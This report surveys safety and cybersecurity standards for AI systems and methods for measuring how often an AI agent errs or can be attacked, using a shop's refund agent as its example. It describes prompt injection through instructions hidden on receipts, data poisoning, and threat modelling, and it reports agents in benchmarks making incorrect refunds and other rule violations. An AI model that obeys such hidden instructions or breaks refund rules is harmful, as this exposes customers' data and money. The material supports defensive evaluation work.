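ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, a limit in what a system can perceive or do. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard classifies driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design and search for unknown ones through testing. Salako and Muhammad note that the standard also covers activities after release. It requires developers to set acceptance criteria but does not give a single figure for all cars.

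This suits learned software much better than a search for broken parts. The refund agent's trouble with messages about two orders is an insufficiency in the same sense. But developers can't count the situations nobody has thought of, so even a long search leaves some doubt about how many hazards remain.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions, all of which could arise at the shop. The shop's ordinary checking program is a safety function without AI that guards a system with AI. If the shop replaced the program with a second language model, the safety function itself would use AI. If a coding assistant wrote the checking program, AI would be a development tool. The report also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can develop it under existing safety standards, can do so with additional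 methods, or cannot yet do so. It gives guidance on deriving acceptance criteria, but as a technical report it contains no binding requirements.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, says part 1 covers the same three uses and should be applied together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the document includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's official list, still listed the whole series as under development.

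Car makers already have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). This publicly available specification adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. According to Salako and Muhammad, it provides a framework for building a convincing safety argument, and the American standard UL 4600 helps reviewers scrutinise the evidence in such an argument. Both documents leave the manufacturer or its regulator to decide what failure rate is tolerable.

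### Attack standards

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, requires manufacturers to list what an attacker might want and trace the paths to it. They rate the impact of each attack on safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy. They also rate how feasible the attack is, rather than estimating how often it will happen. One common method considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

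The shop could use the same method, because it had found the frequency of attacks too hard to predict. Hiding instructions on a receipt takes an afternoon and no special equipment, so the attack is highly feasible. Stealing the shop's payment keys might take months and help from an employee. But the resulting values are ranks, so a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2, and Cox's objections to risk matrices apply to them.

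ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, wrote EN 304 223 specifically for AI. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Developers must, for example, assess threats, document their data and models, test before release and give the system no more access to other systems than it needs. An auditor can check most of these points with a yes or a no, which makes the standard practical for a small company. But none of the principles sets a maximum attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker succeeds, so the refund agent could satisfy all 13 and still obey one in twenty hidden instructions.

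The draft European standard prEN 18282, released for public enquiry in May 2026 as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more detailed. Providers identify the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks matter, then select measures and test them. The measures fall under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, a provider therefore has to consider how it would notice poisoned data, repair the model and limit the damage, as well as how to filter the data at the start.

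The draft lets a provider "apply alternative measures" where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. It explains that methods are still evolving and are more mature for some kinds of system than for others. It also states that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and sets the objective as "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art.

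The flexibility is sensible, because no provider can deliver complete protection from prompt injection. But it leaves much of the decision to the provider's written justification. The draft's scope offers "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal", and one clause covers acceptance criteria for tests. Such criteria can show whether a filter meets a goal of blocking 95% of attacks, but not whether the remaining 5% is tolerable when one success would expose medical records.

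The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider that follows it must still protect its servers and passwords. Some of the rules it leaves out will come from standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. The first appeared on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it contains generic principles for managing security from design to decommissioning, and more than 30 further standards are in preparation. Detailed requirements will come in the standards for particular products. If a high-risk AI system is also a product with digital elements, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

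### Article 15 and its unfinished standards

Article 15 of the AI Act covers both errors and attacks. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under paragraph 4, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. Paragraph 5 covers attacks by unauthorised third parties and lists data poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It does not mention prompt injection, but prEN 18282 defines both direct injection, which an attacker types in, and indirect injection, which arrives in a document.

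The Act gives no figure for "appropriate" and leaves much of the word's practical meaning to the harmonised standards. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider sets criteria for each risk that remains after its safety measures, and separate criteria for all the remaining risks together.

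A single numerical limit would make little sense in a standard that covers both exam grading and medical devices. But without one, two providers of similar systems could adopt limits a hundred times apart. A reviewer can at least challenge a provider's written criteria more easily than an unstated judgement.

The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to organisations. If the shop used the draft voluntarily, its assessment would clearly include the cancelled medical supplies and the exposed purchases, but not the shop's own losses from forged receipts. The draft also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, even when it is intentional, so a customer who talks the agent into breaking the refund policy could appear in both the risk assessment and the security assessment.

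The standards on accuracy and robustness have fallen furthest behind. AESIA's *Accuracy guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, referred readers to a draft called prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists that document under the old title, but the abstract now describes requirements for transparency. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, part 1 of the same series, covers only logging. Accuracy has moved to part 4 and robustness to part 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects. A claim of conformity with "prEN 18229" is therefore unclear unless it names the part and the draft.

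StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as providing terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. The accuracy part is therefore more likely to regulate how providers choose and report their metrics than to require a specific level, such as 99% accuracy.

Late standards have already led lawmakers to postpone the Act's high-risk rules. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act to postpone the rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the European Parliament, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The accuracy and robustness projects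 began about 16 months before the earlier date.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the public enquiry is positive, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, so some first editions may be published with known objections unresolved. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish *prEN 18282* on 12 January 2027.

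So far, only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gives providers the presumption of conformity. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had listed it. Providers can use the standard to show that they have a sound quality management system, but not that their AI systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

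### China and the United States

China's standard YD/T 7173-2026, on managing the risks of AI systems, took effect on 1 November 2026. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a checklist of risks, each with matching controls, and four grades from low to severe. A small financial loss to an organisation is low, while the shutdown of a key business operation or a leak of key data is severe. These examples concern harm to organisations, which the European draft on risk management leaves out. The standard covers eight qualities, including reliability, safety and privacy. Its use of "reliability" is unusual because it includes a requirement for mechanisms that align a system with human values so that it produces less harmful content. The report mentions no maximum failure rate.

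A new international project on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts, does include a figure. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language report from the broadcaster CRI, quotes Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute. Li gives a ceiling of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving. The project would divide this ceiling among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. For example, if any of ten subsystems could cause an incident by itself, an equal split would allow each one incident per 100,000 hours.

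If an "incident" means a dangerous failure, this target looks lax next to the SIL figures. Even SIL 1, the least demanding level, allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of continuous use, so the ceiling for the whole car is ten times higher. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drove ten hours a day could have an incident every day and still meet the target. However, the report doesn't define "incident". The target could be strict if the term covers every unnecessary braking, but it is very weak if the term covers only crashes with injuries.

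Even a count of software failures can hide this difference. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by letting a car proceed into danger. They show that an assessor whose log records both simply as "failure" can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. Li's figure will therefore be useful only with a definition of an incident, a separate limit for dangerous incidents and a statement of which hours count.

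The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Its best-known general guide, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Rules for particular products, such as cars and medical devices, still apply when those products contain AI.

In July 2023, seven large AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also voluntarily promised the White House that internal and external experts would test the security of their systems before release. The commitments set no maximum failure rate or attack success rate, so a buyer still needs separate evidence of how often a model fails.

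The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Standard or law | Risk covered | Status | Does it set a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Errors | Published | Yes for safety functions, but software earns its level through methods |
| ISO 26262 | Errors | Published | Only for random hardware faults |
| DO-178C | Errors | Published | No failure rate, only objectives and test coverage |
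| ISO 21448 | Errors without a fault, foreseeable misuse | Published | No, the developer sets the criteria |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Errors | Published as guidance | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors | Published | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Errors, with some treatment of attacks | In development | None in its stated scope |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Published | Risk values from 1 to 5, but no maximum attack rate |
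| ETSI EN 304 223 | Attacks | Published | No |
| prEN 18282 | Attacks | Draft, planned for January 2027 | Offers "objective criteria", with no figure in its scope |
| prEN 18228 | Errors and foreseeable misuse | Draft | No, the provider sets the criteria |
| prEN 18229, parts 4 and 5 | Accuracy and robustness | Projects begun in August 2026 | Not yet known |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and listed in the Official Journal | No |
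| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Errors and attacks | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, it requires an "appropriate" level |
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | Attacks | Published in November 2026 | No, it contains generic principles |
| YD/T 7173-2026 | Errors and attacks | In force since November 2026 | Four risk grades, with no reported failure rate |
| China-led automotive project | Errors | Project approved | Proposed ceiling of one incident per 10,000 hours |
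| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Errors and attacks | Published, voluntary | No |
| US company commitments of July 2023 | Mainly misuse and attacks | Voluntary | No |

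## Measuring how often a system errs

Most standards let the provider set the acceptable failure rate, so the shop has to produce its own evidence. It decided that the refund agent may attempt a bad action, such as emailing one customer's purchases to another, on at most 2 requests in 10,000. The obvious way to check this is to give the agent many requests and count the attempts. A short calculation shows how many requests are needed, and for strict targets the number is discouragingly large.

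### What a clean test run proves

Suppose testers pick $n$ requests at random from real use and the agent handles all of them without a bad action. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$ and the requests are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the rate for which

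$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claimed failure rate of $p$ therefore takes about $3/p$ tests without a failure. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small.

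| Claim | Clean tests needed | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a bad action on at most 2 requests in 10,000 | 15,000 | 11 days of the shop's requests |
| The agent and the check together expose data on at most 2 requests in 10 million | 15 million | 30 years of the shop's requests |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years of continuous flight |

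The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, in which an agent worse than the target would pass less than one time in twenty. The probability that an agent that passes meets the target can be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how good such agents usually are.

Requiring a test with no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that attempts a bad action once in 10,000 requests errs at half the rate the shop allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 requests without a failure. The shop can instead permit some failures and run a longer test. To support the same claim, it needs about 23,700 requests if it permits one failure and about 31,500 if it permits two. It should choose one of these plans before the test begins, because a tester who keeps extending the run until the agent passes will approve bad agents more often than the intended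 5%.

### Where testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software against a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

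Butler and Finelli also considered the shortcut of extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. They concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software.

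Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion for an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program. After watching it run for some time without a failure, the assessor should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without one. By this reasoning, 15,000 requests without a bad action would give the shop even odds of another 11 days without one. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way for better statistics to avoid this, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

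These conclusions help explain the gap in the standards. Littlewood and Strigini quote an early version of the aircraft software standard, whose drafters had found no trustworthy way to estimate the probability of software errors. By contrast, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate software at SIL 4, the strictest level, though it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

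The argument applies to extreme targets and is no excuse for leaving modest ones untested. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) showed that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

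Butler and Finelli had noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight software gets ten inputs a second. The refund agent is closer to the exception, since the shop receives about one request a minute and can run thousands of simulated requests in parallel. Even 15 million runs might be affordable, but it is harder to find 15 million realistic requests and know the right response to each. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 2011, when they wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts now concerned the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an output was correct.

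The shop avoided 15 million tests by dividing its target between the agent and the checking program, but it still has to test the checking program. To show that the program misses at most 1 bad action in 1,000, the shop must run it on 3,000 bad actions and see it catch every one. An agent that just meets its target would take the same 15 million requests to produce that many. The shop can instead plant thousands of bad actions in an afternoon, but planted mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones.

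Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. A test with mistakes planted in easy messages would therefore make the check look better than it is.

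### Using evidence from before the test

One reply to these limits is that assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers worked and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge, called a prior, with test results. The weakness is that an optimistic assessor can choose an optimistic prior. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to show that a program will probably run for a million hours before it fails, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must already believe it almost fully before the test begins.

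Conservative Bayesian inference limits this optimism. As Salako and Muhammad explain, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence supports, then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give after the test.

A simple case shows how this works. Before testing, the shop has confidence $\theta$ that the agent's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and it wants to claim that the rate is at most $b$, where $b$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest on a rate just above $b$. After $n$ clean tests, the confidence in the claim is at least

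$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

For the refund agent, $b$ is 2 in 10,000. Suppose the developers were aiming for a rate ten times lower, so $\varepsilon$ is 2 in 100,000.

| Confidence before the test that the agent meets the stricter figure | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,200 |

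The shop saves most of the testing if its prior confidence is strong, but with even odds it needs at least the 15,000 tests given by the rule of three. If the prior belief is only that the agent meets the claim, so that $\varepsilon$ equals $b$, tests without errors add no guaranteed confidence, because the worst case is an agent exactly at the limit.

The assessor also needs evidence for the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much confidence a track record justifies. If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Three successes justify 80% confidence and eight justify 90%. But a success here means an earlier agent met the stricter figure of 2 in 100,000, and demonstrating that for a single agent takes 150,000 clean requests. Prior evidence therefore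 shortens a test only when somebody has already gathered it, for example from years of service.

The method also assumes that the earlier projects resemble the new one, that tests are independent, that the mix of requests is stable and that whoever judges the results makes no mistakes. Salako and Muhammad concede that independence is at best approximate for a system that makes decisions in quick succession, and they recommend checking how much the conclusion depends on that assumption. Nobody has a good measure of how closely one language model resembles another, so an organization that changes models should not rely heavily on a prior drawn from its earlier projects.

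### Why a benchmark average is not a failure rate

Buyers of AI systems usually see benchmark scores rather than failure-free test runs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the results, and the headline figure is the share of tasks a system completes. Pan and colleagues object that this average measures capability, not the probability that a system will perform correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time somebody uses it.

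One problem is the small size of test sets. A common one for general assistants has 165 tasks. By the rule of three, an agent that completed all of them could still fail on 1 task in 55, which is about 90 times the rate the shop allows. Running each task five times does not give 825 independent tests, because an agent's results on repeated runs of the same task tend to be similar.

The average also leaves out how the failures are spread. Consider two agents that each succeed on 90% of attempts. The steady agent always completes the same nine tenths of its tasks and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt. Their benchmark scores are the same, but the figures differ when testers repeat each task eight times:

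| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The 43% is $0.9^8$. Researchers write "pass@k" for the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts and "pass^k" for the chance that all $k$ succeed. A programmer who can try eight solutions and keep one that works should care about pass@8, which favours the erratic agent. The shop cannot discard its failures in this way, because once an email has exposed a customer's address, the address stays exposed even if the next seven emails are correct.

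Outcome consistency comes from Rabanser and colleagues, whose formula is equivalent to

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1 - 4 s_t (1 - s_t)\bigr],$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $s_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. For the erratic agent each task contributes $1 - 4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 0.64. An agent that fails everything also scores 1.0, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. It also flatters erratic agents when testers make few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average.

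### Reliability across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues used this measure and eleven others to find out whether newer models are more reliable as well as more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings, cancel them and pay refunds. They ran every task five times and, where possible, set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero.

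The twelve metrics fall under four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics | How the team measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, same use of resources | Comparing the five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Success with the disturbance divided by success without it |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asking the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
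| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations | Having a language model read the record of each run |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the agent's ability to report higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence in everything and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so its confidence would not help staff decide which refunds to review. The Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both.

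Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Most models coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, although the team tested only a limited range of both. Outcome consistency remained low, and agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Some models still did worse when an instruction was reworded, even though they handled tool faults well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

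The most relevant result for the refund agent is that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models on τ-bench. Severe violations were rare.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters, and the team treats any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. The separate safety score can still hide how severe violations are. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a low-severity violation counts 0.25 and a high-severity one counts 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a low-severity one on 4%. An assessor should therefore ask for both the probability and the average severity.

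Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs separate measurement because real models are far from perfect. Their argument is convincing for long tasks with tools, where one agent can be steady and another erratic even though their accuracy is equal. It gets weaker as accuracy approaches 100%, since less room remains for inconsistency.

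The findings are also limited because the two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work and the team tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. The safety results depend on judgements by GPT-4o, an older model. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may have made them look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The team also excluded deliberate attacks, so none of the twelve metrics measures attack risk.

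### Easy questions asked repeatedly

The newest models in that comparison included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence about later models. These Google researchers tested 18 models, most of them released since late July, on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The models had no tools, and each answered every question six times.

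The main measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. For a single question with $c$ correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers chosen at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

One wrong answer in six reduces a question's score from 1 to 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one wrong answer in 24 reduces the family's score by two thirds.

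The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter measure, which required every answer to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the stricter measure.

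Some of this fall is arithmetic, since any failure rate compounds over 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all questions, its 97.8% would have become about 70%. It scored 92.4% because, like the steady agent, it nearly always misses the same questions. In four attempts, it succeeded at least once on 97.9% of questions and all four times on 97.5%. The smaller GPT-6 Luna is closer to the erratic agent, with 85.4% and 60.9% on the same two measures. On average across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

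These results are more encouraging about recent progress than those of Rabanser and colleagues. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-try score rose from 85.7% to 93.4% and the strict score from 49.7% to 73.7%. The two benchmarks are hard to compare because one uses short questions and the other uses long tasks with tools, where each step is another chance to fail. The findings on model size also appear to conflict. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that larger models generally did better. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since an agent that fails every time gets credit for outcome consistency but not on the strict score.

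Vision was the main weakness, accounting for about 73% of wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The shop should therefore test photographed receipts separately and should not expect paying for more reasoning to fix problems with them.

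Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. A company that uses a second language model to check the first, and multiplies their failure rates, could therefore underestimate how often both fail.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam is harder than ordinary use and its scores are not everyday failure rates. The questions are "easy" in the sense that at least three of four people solved the original question in every family, but a single person working without a calculator or other tools was right only 90.8% of the time, which the best models beat on one try. People were not asked to answer 16 times, so the exam cannot show whether they are more consistent than the models.

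### How the measurement itself goes wrong

The rule of three assumes that test requests resemble real ones, since a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Suppose the refund agent attempts a bad action on 1 in 100 requests with blurred receipts and on 1 in 20,000 other requests. If 1% of the test requests have blurred receipts, the agent's overall failure rate is about 1.5 in 10,000, which meets the target. If a new phone app then raises the share of blurred receipts to 3%, the rate rises to about 3.5 in 10,000 and the agent misses the target. If the shop measures the failure rate for each kind of request separately, it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

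Test requests can also be less independent than they look. Forty messages from one customer about the same parcel may count as little more than one test. Requests generated by a language model can have the same problem, since 15,000 of them may be variations on a few hundred ideas.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues report a finding by Cuadron and others that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench had errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. They used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on those than on the full set, and so was predictability, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when it is marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. Kelly and colleagues found similar problems in much simpler material. Of the 251 question families whose original question people found easy, they discarded 115 after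 an audit because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task.

Few organisations can pay people to mark 15,000 results, which would take 500 hours at two minutes each, so testers often use a language model as the grader. If the grader misses one failure in five at random, testers see only 80% of the failures, and the shop can make up for this with 18,750 clean tests instead of 15,000. But graders rarely err at random. If the grader misreads foreign dates in the same way as the agent, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

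False alarms matter too when the target rate is low. Kelly and colleagues graded answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and had another company's model review a sample of those marked wrong. That model flagged about 3% of the sample as possibly correct, equivalent to about 0.3% of all answers. This hardly affects a score of 86%, but it is 15 times the failure rate the shop wants to detect. At that rate, 15,000 tests would produce about 45 false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one. The review covered only answers marked wrong, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

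Even with a perfect grader, the measured error rate depends on what counts as a failure. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure because the questions are harmless, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. The shop could reasonably exclude referrals to staff from the rate of bad actions and count them separately, since an agent that referred every request would pass the 15,000 tests but be useless.

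Finally, the evidence applies only to the version tested. If the agent makes a mistake on test 9,000 and the developers fix it, the testers cannot just resume at test 9,001. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. To be confident in the fix, testers have to run the new version for a long time as well. This is particularly difficult with a retrained model, because retraining can change its behaviour on any request.

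The version can also change without the customer doing anything. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the time of the main test, Google had withdrawn it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A shop that had tested the older model could have been relying on one it had never tested. A shop should lock the version it uses if the supplier allows this.

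Some evidence collected before a system was changed can still be used afterward. Salako and Muhammad cite extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry over evidence from an earlier version if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable when a programmer corrects one rule in the checking program. It is harder to justify for a new language model, which may be better on average but worse on blurred receipts.

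## Measuring how well a system resists attack

To measure attack risk, testers have to write hostile inputs themselves rather than rely on ordinary requests, and the result depends on how hard they try. They write a threat model, list the attacks possible under it, rate them and test the most serious ones. They then report the outcome together with the attacker's budget, which is the number of attempts, time, money and knowledge of the system they allowed themselves.

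### Writing the threat model

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. The refund agent's threat model might start with four people:

| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraudster | Money | How the agent replies | Their own messages and receipts |
| Someone looking for a particular customer | That person's address or purchases | The customer's name | Their own messages and receipts |
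| Data thief | As many records as possible | Which model the shop uses | Hundreds of accounts opened for the purpose |
| Dishonest employee | Money or data | The agent's instructions and the checking program | The order database |

The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference to the test. A white-box attacker can see everything inside the model, including its numerical weights. A grey-box attacker knows some of the internals, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The fraudster is a black-box attacker unless the shop built its agent on a model that anyone can download, in which case the fraudster can study a copy.

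Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The shop should therefore assume that the agent's instructions will leak, and give them to its testers.

The threat model also has to define success. Since the shop limits each outsider to one other customer's record, the testers need to count exposed records as well as successful attacks. The threat model can exclude some attackers, such as a burglar at the supplier's data centre, as long as someone else is assessing them.

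### Listing the kinds of attack

The usual checklist of attacks on machine learning comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published as report AI 100-2 by the American standards agency NIST. It lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for systems that make predictions, and adds misuse for systems that generate text or images.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example at the shop |
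|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | The agent accepts a doctored receipt as genuine |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the data a model learns from | Planted records of past cases teach the agent to approve a certain kind of claim |
| Privacy attack | Extracts information that should stay private | The agent repeats another customer's purchases |
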